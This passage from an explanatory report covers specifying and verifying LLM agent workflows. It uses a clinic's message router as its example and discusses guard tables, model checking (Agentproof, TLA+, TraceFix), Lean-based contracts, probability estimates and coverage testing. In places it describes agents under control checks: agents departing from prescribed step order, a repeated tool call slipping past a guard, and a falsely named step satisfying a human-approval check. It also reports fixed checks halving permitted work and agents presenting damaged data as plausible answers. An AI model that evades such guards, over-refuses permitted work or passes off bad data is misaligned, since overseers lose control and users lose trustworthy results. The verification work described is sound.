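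| Urgent message to renewal or appointment | Nobody reads it as urgent | 1 a month | 1/600, or 0.17% |
| Urgent message to clerk | A person reads it within the hour | 1 a day | 1/20, or 5% |
| Non-urgent message to nurse | Unneeded call, and urgent patients may wait | 60 a day | 60/980, or 6.1% |
| Renewal request to appointment | One extra message | 10 a day | 10/410, or 2.4% |

Router B from the earlier comparison, which found 18 of the 20 urgent patients, fails this specification. Its 60 unneeded calls use up the nurse's allowance, and its two misses a day exceed the limit even if both go to the clerk. The third limit depends on the clerk reading messages within the hour, so a long queue can violate the specification even if the router doesn't change.

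The strictest limit is also the hardest to demonstrate, because confirming an error rate below 0.17% takes far more urgent messages than the clinic receives in a month.

### Do fixed tables defeat the purpose of an agent?

Developers use language models because people's requests don't fit a form. A patient may ask for a refill and an appointment in one message, and a table with one label per message can't record both. The clinic could let the model propose several labels, but four labels have 15 combinations, and somebody must decide how to handle each one, for example whether a refill waits when the message also needs the nurse.

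Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) offer some evidence of the downside in *PolicyGuide*. They ran a GPT-5.4 agent four times on each of 50 simulated airline tasks. In some tasks the agent had to refuse a change that the airline's policy forbids, and in the others it had to complete a permitted one. They compared the agent alone with the agent under two kinds of control. The first is fixed checks in code that run when the agent calls a tool. The second, PolicyGuide, uses another language model to follow a workflow graph of the policy and tell the agent which step is still missing.

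| Control | Forbidden changes handled correctly | Permitted changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Fixed checks in code | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The fixed checks prevented most of the remaining violations but also halved the useful work, which is a serious drawback. The loss looks smaller by a stricter measure, the share of permitted changes that the agent completed on all four attempts. That share was 19.2% both with and without the checks, so the checks prevented work that the agent did only some of the time.

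PolicyGuide's results suggest that refusing without offering a next step causes much of the trouble. The clinic's row 4 avoids this by asking an unverified patient for identification and then continuing. Every guard that can fail should have such a next step. Kang and colleagues also tried putting the graph in the agent's own prompt, without the second model. The share of retail tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts fell from 57.5% with no graph to 35%, which is another reason to keep the table out of the prompt.

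However, PolicyGuide can't replace the guard table, because the clinic needs a check on automatic renewals that works every time. In PolicyGuide, a language model judges whether each step is complete, and the code stops only the first unauthorized change after each customer message. If an agent ignored the advice and repeated the call, the call would go through.

The objection is stronger for open-ended work, such as research or programming, where nobody can list the branches in advance. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with one narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. Even in open-ended work, developers can usually list the few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending money, write guards for those, and leave the other steps to the model. The clinic's table similarly lets the model interpret any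 message and word any question to a patient, but doesn't let it issue a prescription by itself.

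## What can be proved about a workflow before it runs?

The clinic's guard table can control automatic renewals only if every path to the renewal step goes through it. Suppose a developer adds a "repeat my last order" button to the patients' app and connects it directly to the renewal step:

```
start        -> classify | repeat_order
classify     -> table
table        -> nurse | renew | ask_identity | appointment | clerk
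ask_identity -> classify
repeat_order -> renew
nurse, renew, appointment, clerk -> end
```

The table is still complete and consistent, but a request for a controlled drug can now reach `renew` without passing through the table. A program can detect this without any information about medicine or language models. It deletes `table` from the graph, lists every node still reachable from `start`, and checks whether `renew` is among them. If the developer connects the button to `table` instead, the same search proves that every path from `start` to `renew` passes through the table.

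That proof holds whatever label the model returns, because the search treats every branch as possible. For the same reason, the proof can't show that the model picks the right branch.

### Reachability, dead ends and livelock

To find the reachable nodes, a program starts at the entry node and follows the edges out of each node it reaches until it finds no new nodes. It examines each edge once, so the search is fast even on large graphs.

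A dead end is a node that has no outgoing edge but isn't an exit. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Those replies are never sent, but urgent emails still go out as before, so a test that used only urgent emails would pass.

In a livelock, the system keeps running steps but can never finish. To find one, the program also searches backwards from the exits. If Reach(v₀) is the set of nodes that control can reach from the entry v₀, and RevReach(F) is the set of nodes with a path to some exit in F, the graph has no livelock or dead end when

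Reach(v₀) ⊆ RevReach(F)

The clinic's identity loop passes because control can leave it through the table. The case can still be left waiting there if the patient never replies, because the graph doesn't model time.

### Rules about order

Some requirements concern the order of steps. Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every step, F p means that p holds now or at some later step, and p U q means that q eventually holds and p holds at every step before then.

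The clinic's rule is "no renewal before the table". A program can turn it into a finite automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states that reads the run one step at a time:

| Automaton state | Next step is `table` | Next step is `renew` | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | passed | violated | waiting |
| passed | passed | passed | passed |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

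To check the rule before the workflow runs, the program searches the graph and the automaton together. It tracks pairs of a node and an automaton state, starting with (`start`, waiting). In the faulty graph, one edge leads to (`repeat_order`, waiting) and the next to (`renew`, violated). That path is a counterexample, which the developer can read and use to fix the graph.

The identity loop gives the graph infinitely many paths, but its ten nodes and the automaton's three states form at most 30 pairs. The program needs to explore each pair only once, so a finite search covers every path.

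### How Agentproof works

Engineers have had tools for this kind of search for decades, but they usually had to describe the system by hand in the tool's language. Xavier and colleagues estimate that this description takes about 60 lines for one eight-node email workflow. Their tool, Agentproof, reads the graph from the framework's objects instead.

The extractor supports four frameworks, which store their graphs differently. LangGraph has explicit nodes and edges, so the extractor mostly copies them. CrewAI has a list of tasks, so the extractor creates a node for each task and adds edges according to whether the tasks run in sequence or under a manager. For AutoGen, it builds a graph of which agent can speak after which. In Google's Agent Development Kit, developers nest agents inside sequences, loops and parallel groups, which the extractor flattens into one graph. It adds entry and exit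 nodes where a framework has none.

The result has eight kinds of node, including tool, language model, router and human, and four kinds of edge: direct, conditional, parallel and loop. Agentproof then runs six structural checks:

| Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | A path leads from the entry to every exit |
| Reverse reachability | Every reachable node has a path to an exit |
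| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge |
| Router shape | Every edge out of a router is marked as conditional |
| Human gate | The graph contains at least one human step |
| Tool declaration | Every tool step names its tools |

The human-gate check is weak. The clinic would pass because it has a clerk, even if no human ever saw a renewal. An optional stricter version takes a list of sensitive tools and uses the delete-and-search method above to check that every path to them goes through a human step.

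Agentproof lets developers add rules about the order of steps in seven forms. They can forbid a step, require one step to follow another (with or without a limit on the number of steps between), require a chain of steps, require one condition to hold until another occurs, or join two rules with "and" or "or". Agentproof compiles each rule to an automaton and searches it together with the graph. It can also run the automaton on live events as a runtime monitor.

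### What it found in 18 workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, six for LangGraph and four for each of the other frameworks. Five had structural defects. Two had dead ends, one had the wrong kind of edge from a router, one had a tool step that didn't specify a tool, and one was a brainstorming workflow in which agents took turns forever and control could never reach the exit.

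Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step. Whether that is a defect depends on what the workflow does, and the team counted one of the ten as a false alarm. They report a precision of 0.75 for this check, excluding findings they considered arguable. This implies that three of the ten were clear violations and six were arguable.

These figures don't measure how common such defects are. The researchers designed the collection to include known mistakes, so "5 of 18" largely reflects how many they put in. They acknowledge this and say that a study of independently written workflows is still needed. The result does show that, in small graphs of 5 to 12 nodes, the tool finds the defects it was built to find.

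The team also wrote 15 rules about the order of steps and compared the search with ten random runs of each workflow. The search found every violation of a forbidden-step or "must follow" rule that the random runs found, plus one they missed, where a drafted email could skip human review. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since the structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

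### Swapped branches and late approvals

Suppose a developer swaps two destinations in the clinic's code, so that the label "nurse" leads to `renew` and "renewal" leads to `nurse`. Urgent patients then get a repeat prescription and no call. All six checks still pass because an edge in Agentproof's formal definition has a start, an end and a kind, but no record of the condition that selects it. The correct and swapped versions therefore have the same graph, and no search of it could reveal the mistake. A unit test that passes the label "nurse" to the routing function would find it.

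A rule can also be wrong. One of the 15 sample rules, labelled "Deploy approval", is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. It requires approval to come after deployment, so a workflow that deploys software and then asks for approval satisfies it. The rule was presumably meant to require approval before deployment.

The automaton printed for this form is weaker still. After the first deployment it waits for an approval, and it reports a violation only if a second deployment comes first. A run that deploys once, never gets approval and ends would pass. (The software itself may be stricter than the printed version.)

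The intended rule is "no deployment until approval", which has the same structure as the clinic's rule. Agentproof's language can't express it directly, because it allows "not" only to forbid a step altogether. The stricter human-gate check can express it if `deploy` is on the list of sensitive tools. All 15 rules fitted the language, but the same team wrote the rules and the language, and acknowledges that it was unlikely to propose rules that didn't fit.

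Language models don't yet remove this difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and check agents' plans, and cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Temporal rules may be easier to translate, but somebody should still test each rule on a few runs that ought to break it.

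### Paths that can't happen and edges that are missing

A graph usually contains paths that no real run can take. The clinic's table limits identification requests to two, but the graph allows the identity loop to repeat any number of times. If the clinic wrote a rule against a third request, the search would report a violation that the counter in the code already prevents. Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

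These extra paths cause only false alarms for rules that forbid something, but they can make the exit checks miss real faults. For example, a loop may have an exit edge whose condition is never true, perhaps because the code resets a counter on each pass. The check finds the edge and passes the graph, even though no run leaves the loop.

The AutoGen workflow in which the writer and the reviewer deadlocked would also have passed Agentproof's checks, because every node was reachable and had a path to the exit. The fault was in the framework, and Agentproof assumes the framework runs the graph correctly.

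Missing edges are more dangerous than extra ones, because the search can't explore a path that isn't in the graph. For example, if the extractor misses a jump that a LangGraph node makes with a `Command`, a pass doesn't cover any path that uses that jump.

The extractor can also misclassify nodes. For LangGraph, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in the name, so it would treat the clinic's `clerk` as a language model and raise a false alarm, which somebody would probably notice. The opposite error is worse, because a model step called `humanize_reply` would count as a person and could satisfy the human-gate check. The researchers plan to use LangGraph's own pause markers instead of names. Their extractors identified every node and edge correctly in 27 test cases, but these used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks rather than code from real projects.

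Some systems change their graph while running, for instance by adding an agent to a team. The earlier proof doesn't cover the new graph, so the system has to repeat the check after each change or forbid changes. Repeating the check on a small graph takes almost no computation.

### Adding data and several agents at once

A checker can rule out impossible paths only if it tracks the values of variables as well as the current node, which model checkers can do. TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of variables and the permitted changes to them. Its model checker, TLC, starts from the initial values and tries every permitted change until it has covered every combination of values the system can reach.

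Phoenix, in *Formal Verification for Agent Orchestration*, a practitioner's guide, gives a TLA+ model of a supervisor that delegates tasks, retries failures and hands over to a person when retries run out. The guide presents it as a proof that the supervisor always finishes. As printed, the model doesn't have that property. Take one agent, a limit of two delegations and a limit of three retries:

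1. The supervisor delegates the task, and the agent fails.
2. The supervisor retries, which uses the second delegation, and the agent fails again.
3. A further retry would exceed the delegation limit. Handing over to a person requires three retries, and the agent has had only one.

No further step is possible in this state. TLC would report it if run with those limits, but might not with others. The model also lacks a fairness condition, a requirement that any step that stays possible eventually happens. Without one, TLA+ allows the system to stop at any point and do nothing forever, so no claim that it "eventually" finishes can hold.

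Phoenix also uses Z3, a program that looks for values that satisfy a formula, to check that a routing function handles every type of query. But Z3 tests only whether the function can return a negative number. The only possible results are the numbers 0 to 4, so the test would pass however badly the function routed queries. As printed, the function sends a query of the senior analyst's type to the research agent whenever the query's complexity is below 8. That may be intended, but the proof doesn't cover it.

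Model checking is most useful when several agents work at the same time, because people are bad at imagining every order of events. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write coordination protocols for 48 tasks with three to seven agents. Wherever an agent would have a choice, the protocol lists the options, and the model checker TLC tries them all. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt. For the other 18, Claude received TLC's counterexample and revised the protocol, and all passed within four rounds. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every check took less than a minute.

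Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 failed checks. In a typical one, a coordinating agent waits for a fixed number of messages and stops when it has them. A worker's tool call fails, so the worker sends its message again, but no agent is left to receive it. A developer might run such a system for weeks before a failed call triggered the deadlock.

The researchers then ran 15 of the tasks with real agents, comparing protocols that had passed TLC with versions that had not. The share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock was 14.1% for the protocols that had passed, down from 31.1%. Some runs still got stuck because each agent received its part of the protocol as text in a prompt. The software blocked messages and locks that the protocol didn't include, but it didn't enforce the order of steps, and agents sometimes departed from that order.

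Xia and colleagues also chose not to check that every run finishes, because a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times. When a check took too long, the repair sometimes simplified the protocol, which could remove behaviour that the task needed.

AgentVerify takes a similar approach to single workflows. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), it treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite-state machine and checks the whole machine against temporal rules. Dantas and colleagues rate the AgentVerify study as having a high risk of bias, their rating for early work with thin evaluation or unquantified claims, so its reported results are less well supported than its approach.

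### Proving that repairs come to an end

A limit on attempts guarantees that one loop ends, but the workflow may still run forever if a later step can send work back to an earlier one. Suppose the clinic's clerk can return a case to `classify`, and the code then resets the count of identity requests. The table allows two more requests to the patient, and if both fail, the case goes back to the clerk. This cycle can repeat forever, even though the limit works as designed each time.

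Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove that such a system ends if it has one limit on returns for the whole run instead of a separate limit for each step. If step v may make m_v attempts before a return resets its count, and the run allows R returns in total, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m_v

A developer can work out the maximum number of attempts before the run starts, because the number of attempts left can go up only when a return is used, and used returns are never restored. For example, two steps with three attempts each can make at most 6 attempts without returns and at most 18 with two returns.

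They also prove that their system never marks a step as done without a verdict from a separate checker, though that verdict may be wrong. When they tested their own catalogue of 69 loops, they found 47 checkers that had already passed code review but could pass work they should have rejected, including one that accepted an invented legal citation.

### Lean4Agent

None of these methods examines what passes between the steps. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, try to cover that with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their system has three layers:

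- The first checks structure, including whether each variable that a step reads has been written by an earlier step.
- The second gives each step preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends. Lean checks that earlier steps and inputs supply every precondition.
- The third checks the record of an actual run against the postconditions to find the step that went wrong.

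In one faulty workflow, a step that searches a paper for evidence returns a list called `snippets`. The next step requires a summary and a list called `passages` with page numbers. The graph is well formed, but the second layer reports that nothing supplies `passages`.

A language model writes each step's preconditions and postconditions from its instructions. People reviewed all 1,460 conditions for the 12 workflows in the main experiment and found 36 mistakes, but correcting them changed no verdict. In the third layer, Lean or ordinary code can check 1,302 of the conditions, and the other 158 need a language model's judgement.

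To see whether the second layer's verdicts matter in practice, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate workflows for two kinds of task. For each kind they randomly chose three workflows that passed the check and three that failed, then ran them with five models:

| Task | Problems | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing hard software bugs | 50 | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved | 14.8 points (10.0 to 19.6) |
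| Questions about AI papers | 100 | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct | 9.1 points (5.7 to 13.1) |

Three workflows per group is a small sample, however many problems each one attempts, so one unusually poor workflow could account for much of a gap between groups. Comparing a workflow before and after a repair is more persuasive because most of the workflow stays the same. In one software workflow, the check showed that later steps had no access to the findings of earlier ones. Fixing this raised the share of bugs solved from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

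Even so, the workflows that passed left about 42% of the software bugs unsolved. One reason is the assumption that the second layer makes about language models, which Wang and colleagues call LLMExec. If s is the state before a step and s′ a state after it, the assumption is

pre(s) ⇒ there is some s′ for which post(s′) holds

A guarantee of correct results would need something much stronger:

pre(s) ⇒ post(s′) holds for every s′ that the model can produce

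The clinic's `classify` step has the precondition "the message is not empty" and the postcondition "the label is correct". A router that mislabels 99 in 100 urgent messages still satisfies the first statement, because a correct label is possible. Lean can then prove that the table receives what it needs, even though the router sends those urgent patients to renewals. The proof shows that the workflow could succeed, but not how often it will.

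A further problem is that the printed Lean code makes the assumption for every definable step, including one with an impossible postcondition, such as 1 = 2. Lean would then accept that an impossible state exists, and from that it can prove anything. The tool's reports of missing preconditions probably don't depend on this, but the library should require evidence that each postcondition is achievable.

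### How often would the clinic miss an urgent patient?

Calculating how often a workflow will reach a given state requires a model with probabilities on its edges. If the chance of each next step depends only on the current state, the model is called a Markov chain. Programs such as PRISM and Storm can compute the probability that a chain reaches a given state. The result is exact for the chain, but the chain may not match the real system. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Storm to compute such probabilities for decisions made by language models.

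The clinic's chain is small enough to work out by hand. It gets n = 20 urgent messages a day. Suppose the router sends a share q = 0.5% of them to renewals or appointments, and a second check then catches a share c of those mistakes. The expected number of missed patients a day is

n × q × (1 − c)

| Second check | Missed per day | Average gap between misses | Missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
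| None | 0.1 | 10 days | 3 |
| Catches 90% of the router's mistakes | 0.01 | 100 days | 0.3 |
| Catches 40% of the router's mistakes | 0.06 | about 17 days | 1.8 |

The clinic's specification allows one such miss a month, so only the 90% check meets it. The gaps between misses are averages. With no second check, and if mistakes occur independently, the chance of at least one miss in any ten days is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

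The 90% and 40% rows could describe the same check. Suppose the clinic tests its second check on ordinary urgent messages and finds that it recognises 90% of them. If its mistakes are independent of the router's, it will also catch 90% of the messages that the router gets wrong. But if the second check is another language model, both may be misled by the same wording, such as a polite request to renew an inhaler. Over 1,000 days, the counts might be:

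| Urgent messages | Check recognises | Check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router correct | 17,960 | 1,940 | 19,900 |
| Router wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The check recognises 90% of all urgent messages but only 40% of the ones that matter here. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same distinction about their own checkers. They can prove that a checker is a separate component that the worker can't alter, but not that the checker and the worker make different mistakes.

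A Markov chain does not show this problem if its builder uses the 90% figure for the second check without considering which messages reach it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method for building chains from records of agent runs and testing whether the current state is enough to predict the next one. On simulated runs of seven agent systems, the predicted chance of success by a given step differed from the observed one by at most 0.053. An error of that size may be small enough for comparing two agents, but it is about ten times the clinic's 0.5% miss rate.

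The clinic therefore has to measure c directly, on urgent messages that the router got wrong. At this miss rate, collecting 100 of them would take about 1,000 days.

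## How should routing be tested, and how much testing is enough?

The proofs about the clinic's graph hold whatever label the model returns. To find out how often that label is right, the clinic has to run the router on messages, check the results, and decide when it has checked enough. For ordinary code, aircraft engineers decide partly by measuring how much of a program their tests have exercised. The clinic can use the same measures for its renewal guard, but they cover very little of what the model does.

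### Coverage measures for aircraft software

DO-178B is the guidance that developers of aircraft software followed to get approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), until DO-178C replaced it. It sorts software into levels, and level A is the strictest. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain its main measures of structural coverage:

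| Measure | What the tests must do | Levels that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | A |

A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, such as "A or B", and A and B are its conditions. Branch coverage, a common measure outside aviation, requires the tests to execute every branch at least once. For an ordinary `if` statement, this is equivalent to decision coverage.

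Two tests give decision coverage of "A or B": one with A true and B false, and one with both false. Since B is false in both, the same tests would pass if the developer had left B out. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) describes MC/DC, a criterion that catches this mistake. For each condition, it requires a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it.

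A decision with n conditions usually needs n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Some decisions in aircraft software have 36 conditions, which means 37 tests instead of about 69 billion. At 100 tests a second, running all 69 billion would take almost 22 years.

### Four tests for the renewal guard

The clinic's renewal guard joins its three conditions with "and", so MC/DC takes one test with all of them true and one test for each condition with only that one false:

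| Test | Label is "renewal" | Identity verified | Drug not controlled | Expected next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | renew automatically |
| 2 | false (it is "appointment") | true | true | appointment |
| 3 | true | false | true | ask for identity |
| 4 | true | true | false | clerk |

If the developer typed "or" instead of "and", or left out a condition, at least one of these tests will produce an automatic renewal when it shouldn't.

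The four tests can still miss the mistake with failed drug lookups. If test 4 uses a controlled drug, it passes even when the code would renew a drug whose status is "unknown". Hayhurst and colleagues describe a similar gap with numeric thresholds. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC for the condition "altitude above 2,500", even if the programmer typed the wrong threshold, as long as it lies between those two values. They recommend testing just below the threshold, at it and just above it. For the clinic's limit of two identity requests, that means counts of 1, 2 and 3. The count should never reach 3, so that test also shows whether the catch-all row raises its alert.

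Developers often spread one guard over several steps in an agent framework, which also makes it easy to test the parts but not the whole. Suppose an early step stores `may_renew`, which is true if the label is "renewal" and the identity is verified. The routing function later checks `may_renew` and the drug. A developer could replace test 3 with a patient who is unverified and also wants a controlled drug, and each of the two expressions would still have full MC/DC. But the drug alone sends that request to the clerk, so the tests would pass even if the identity check were missing. Hayhurst and colleagues show the same weakness in a decision split over two statements. Testing the guard as a whole, from the label to the next step, solves the problem.

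The clinic's table has only 90 combinations, so a script can run them all and compare each result with the written rule. MC/DC is more useful for guards with too many conditions to test every combination.

Full coverage also can't reveal a rule that nobody implemented. If the clinic forgot to implement the time limit on identity requests, tests could cover every line without exposing the omission. Under DO-178B, engineers are therefore expected to derive tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find code that those tests didn't reach. Writing tests from the code just to raise the percentage doesn't check whether the code meets the requirements.

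### One condition hides the whole model

MC/DC treats "label is renewal" as a single condition, which tests 1 and 2 cover. A developer could run those tests with the messages "Please renew my inhaler" and "Can I book a check-up?", or set the labels by hand without calling the model. Coverage would be 100% either way, but the patient who has used the inhaler every hour since last night could still be routed to renewals.

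Measuring code coverage inside the model wouldn't help much. The program that runs a language model does largely the same arithmetic for every message, so a single message runs nearly all of its code.

Code coverage captures little of how an agent routes requests. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from BMW and Amazon Web Services that answers drivers' questions, updates their records, diagnoses their cars and books appointments. The prototype's coverage report lists 136 statements and 20 branches, with 96% coverage. Drivers can phrase a request in countless ways and in several languages, and the 20 branches don't include the model's choice of tool for each phrasing.

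### Control coupling

Components that pass their own tests can still fail together. Suppose a developer changes the classifying step so that it stores "Nurse" and "Renewal", while the guard table expects "nurse" and "renewal". Each step still passes its tests, because those tests use that step's spelling. In the running system, no label matches, and every message falls through to the clerk, including the urgent ones.

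Aircraft engineers look for such faults by analysing coupling. Rapita Systems' *Discover Data Coupling & Control Coupling* defines control coupling as the ways components invoke one another and affect one another's execution paths. Data coupling is the exchange of data between them. DO-178B calls for engineers to confirm that their tests have exercised both, but it doesn't define how much testing is enough.

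Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 2 Handbook*, propose covering every dependency between components. Engineers list the dependencies, choose how to verify each one, and write a justification for any that no test exercises. The handbook covers four kinds of dependency, and the clinic has examples of each:

| Dependency | At the clinic | A test that exercises it |
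|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The guard table runs before any renewal | Run whole cases and check the recorded order of steps |
| Timing | The backup patterns take over after ten seconds | Delay the model's reply by eleven seconds |
| Control | The label determines the next step | Supply each of the five labels in turn |
| Data | The guard table reads the drug status that the lookup wrote | Make the lookup fail and check that the table receives "unknown" |

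None of these tests needs a live model, and most of them are quick to write.

The method has a known limit when a program chooses at run time which component to call. Chilenski and Kurtz accept such calls only if any of the candidates could stand in for the general type without causing a failure. They say that nobody has a definitive answer on how to test these calls adequately, and a follow-up FAA report repeats this. Handoffs between agents are a harder case because the model picks the target at run time and the agents aren't interchangeable. A billing agent, for example, can't stand in for technical support. Testing every handoff once doesn't establish that the model will choose the right one.

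### Scripted models and recorded traces

A scripted model is a stand-in that returns replies the tester wrote in advance. Kohl and colleagues combine it with traces, which record every model and tool call, and with assertions, which stop the test if the trace differs from what the tester expects.

In one test, a scripted model greets a driver, scans the car and reports that everything is fine. The test then switches to the real model, and the driver asks for winter tyres on Monday. The trace must show a search for free appointments and a booking with the reason "install winter tires". Scripting the opening lets the tester reach this point in the conversation every time. Another test checks that an agent diagnosing faults in cloud services looks up the system's architecture before it reads the error logs. The order matters because several services produce similar errors.

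If a test's script contains the tool call, the test is useful for checking that the surrounding code carries out the call correctly, but it doesn't test the model's choice of tool. The published examples also check only that the trace includes the expected tool call. At the clinic, a run that called the nurse and also renewed the inhaler would pass such a check, so the test needs a second assertion that the inhaler was not renewed.

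Kohl and colleagues report that these tests made it faster to find the causes of failures, but they have no measurements and say a large comparative study is still needed.

Tests with a live model need different pass rules from scripted tests. If a suite has 100 live tests and an acceptable system passes each one 95% of the time, the whole suite passes only 0.6% of the time. Developers soon learn to rerun failed tests, which can hide real faults. If a test passes whenever at least one of three attempts succeeds, a router that is wrong half the time passes it 87.5% of the time. *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026) separates scripted tests, which run offline and give the same result every time, from repeated live runs, which give an estimate with a margin of uncertainty. A single failure in a scripted test can reasonably block a release, but a live result should be compared with a limit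 set in advance.

### Coverage of agents, tools and handoffs

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, measure coverage on the graph of agents and tools instead of on lines of code. They have four criteria, which require the tests to:

- reach every agent that control can get to from the start
- make each agent use every tool it is allowed to use
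- produce explicit evidence, such as a logged refusal, for every tool an agent must not use
- make every declared transfer between agents

Each item on the resulting list is called an obligation. A small airline example from the OpenAI Agents SDK has 13 obligations: three agents (triage, questions and seat booking), two allowed pairs of agent and tool, four restricted pairs and four transfers.

A language model writes a customer message for each obligation without naming the agent or tool. The test program runs the workflow with fake tools and looks for the required event in the trace. If the event is missing, the language model receives a description of what happened and tries again, with at most five attempts in total.

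One of these searches shows that a covered transfer can be weak evidence. The aim was to trigger a handoff from a general assistant to a Spanish-speaking one. The general assistant answered the first three messages itself. The fourth asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and triggered the handoff. The transfer counts as covered, although most of the requests for Spanish did not trigger it. "Please put me through to a nurse" would cover the clinic's nurse branch in the same way.

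The researchers applied the method to ten workflows built on the same SDK, with 403 obligations:

| Obligation | Number | Result in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an agent | 49 | no separate run-time result |
| Use an allowed tool | 65 | 45 observed (69.2%) |
| Probe a restricted tool | 248 | 23 forbidden calls attempted (9.3%) |
| Transfer to another agent | 41 | 31 observed (75.6%) |

The abstract and introduction report 54 of 75 allowed tools and 36 of 48 transfers, which differ from the figures in the table. The table is almost certainly correct, because its figures match the results for the ten individual workflows and add up to 403 obligations, while the abstract's would add up to 420.

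Tools were much easier to reach when they were close to the start. The tests reached all seven allowed tools in the four workflows where each was at most one transfer away. Many of the misses elsewhere involved targets two transfers away or specialists with overlapping jobs. However, 11 of the 20 missed tools belonged to one investment workflow, where many of the supposed tools were handoff-like objects that the test program couldn't call. The 69.2% figure therefore partly reflects the test program's limits.

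Many of the 23 forbidden calls probably couldn't have happened in the original programs, because the SDK would normally show a model only the tools its developer had given it. To detect violations, the researchers supplied stand-ins for the restricted tools, which logged and refused any attempted call. The results do show which agents would make forbidden calls if a later change gave them access. The extraction step also seems to have marked every undeclared agent-tool pair as restricted, although undeclared pairs create no obligation under the paper's definitions. In all ten workflows, the number of restricted pairs equals the number of all possible pairs minus the allowed ones.

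The 9.3% is also not a rate per message, because each probe had up to five attempts to provoke the call. One workflow supplied 132 of the 248 pairs but only six of the violations, while a small social-media workflow had two violations in three pairs. A workflow with no violations resisted the messages in this experiment, but Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that this does not guarantee safety.

All the results come from single runs in which gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model, both wrote the test messages and ran the agents. The ten workflows took about 11 hours. On the airline example, the researchers also compared loose and strict routing prompts. Both versions covered both allowed tools, so the comparison could not show an improvement in coverage. According to the description of the set-up, the strict wording was in the prompt of the model that writes the test messages, so the result provides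 little evidence about how to write a router's own prompt.

In a further test, the airline's tools returned damaged data. The agents passed because they called the right tool, didn't crash and didn't reveal the raw error. Sometimes they turned the damaged data into a plausible-looking answer, which still counted as a pass.

### Pairs of messages

To test the decision itself, the clinic has to vary the messages. A metamorphic test sends two related messages to the router and checks the relation between the results. Some changes to a message should leave the branch alone, and others should move it:

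| First message | Second message | Expected relation |
|---|---|---|
| "Please renew my inhaler, it's nearly empty." | "Could I get another inhaler? Almost out." | same branch |
| "Please renew my inhaler, it's nearly empty." | "Please renew my inhaler, it's nearly empty because I need it every hour." | moves to nurse |
| "Can I book a check-up?" | The same question in German | same branch |
| "I have chest pain." | "My father once had chest pain. Can I book a check-up?" | moves to appointment |

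Testing whether a reworded message takes the same branch as the original doesn't require knowing which branch is correct, so the clinic could reword thousands of old messages without labelling them. But a router that sent every message to the clerk would pass all of these tests, so the clinic also needs pairs of messages that must take different branches.

Kohl and colleagues apply the same idea across languages. A request for events in Munich should call the same tool with the same city whether the user writes in English, German or Chinese. The test checks the tool call in the trace, so nobody has to judge an answer in Chinese.

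A person should check the reworded messages, at least the urgent ones. If a language model turns "I need it every hour" into "I use it regularly", it has removed the symptom, and a different branch may be correct. The test should also compare only which branch was chosen, because earlier work on paraphrases found that many apparent failures were harmless differences in a tool's arguments.

Random variation can look like sensitivity to wording. If a router misroutes a message 5% of the time, two runs of the same message will disagree in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of cases. The clinic should therefore send each original message twice and count only the disagreement that rewording adds.

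Testers can extend the aviation advice about thresholds with boundary cases, a series of messages that differ in one detail, such as whether a patient has used the inhaler one, three, six or ten times today. Nurses mark where the branch should change, and the tester compares that with where it actually changes. A label that switches to "nurse" at three uses and back to "renewal" at six would reveal a problem even if the nurses couldn't agree on the right number.

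### Deliberate faults

Mutation testing measures the quality of the tests. A developer introduces a small fault, called a mutant, and runs the test suite. If no test fails, the suite would probably miss a similar accident. The mutation score is

score = mutants detected / mutants that change the system's behaviour

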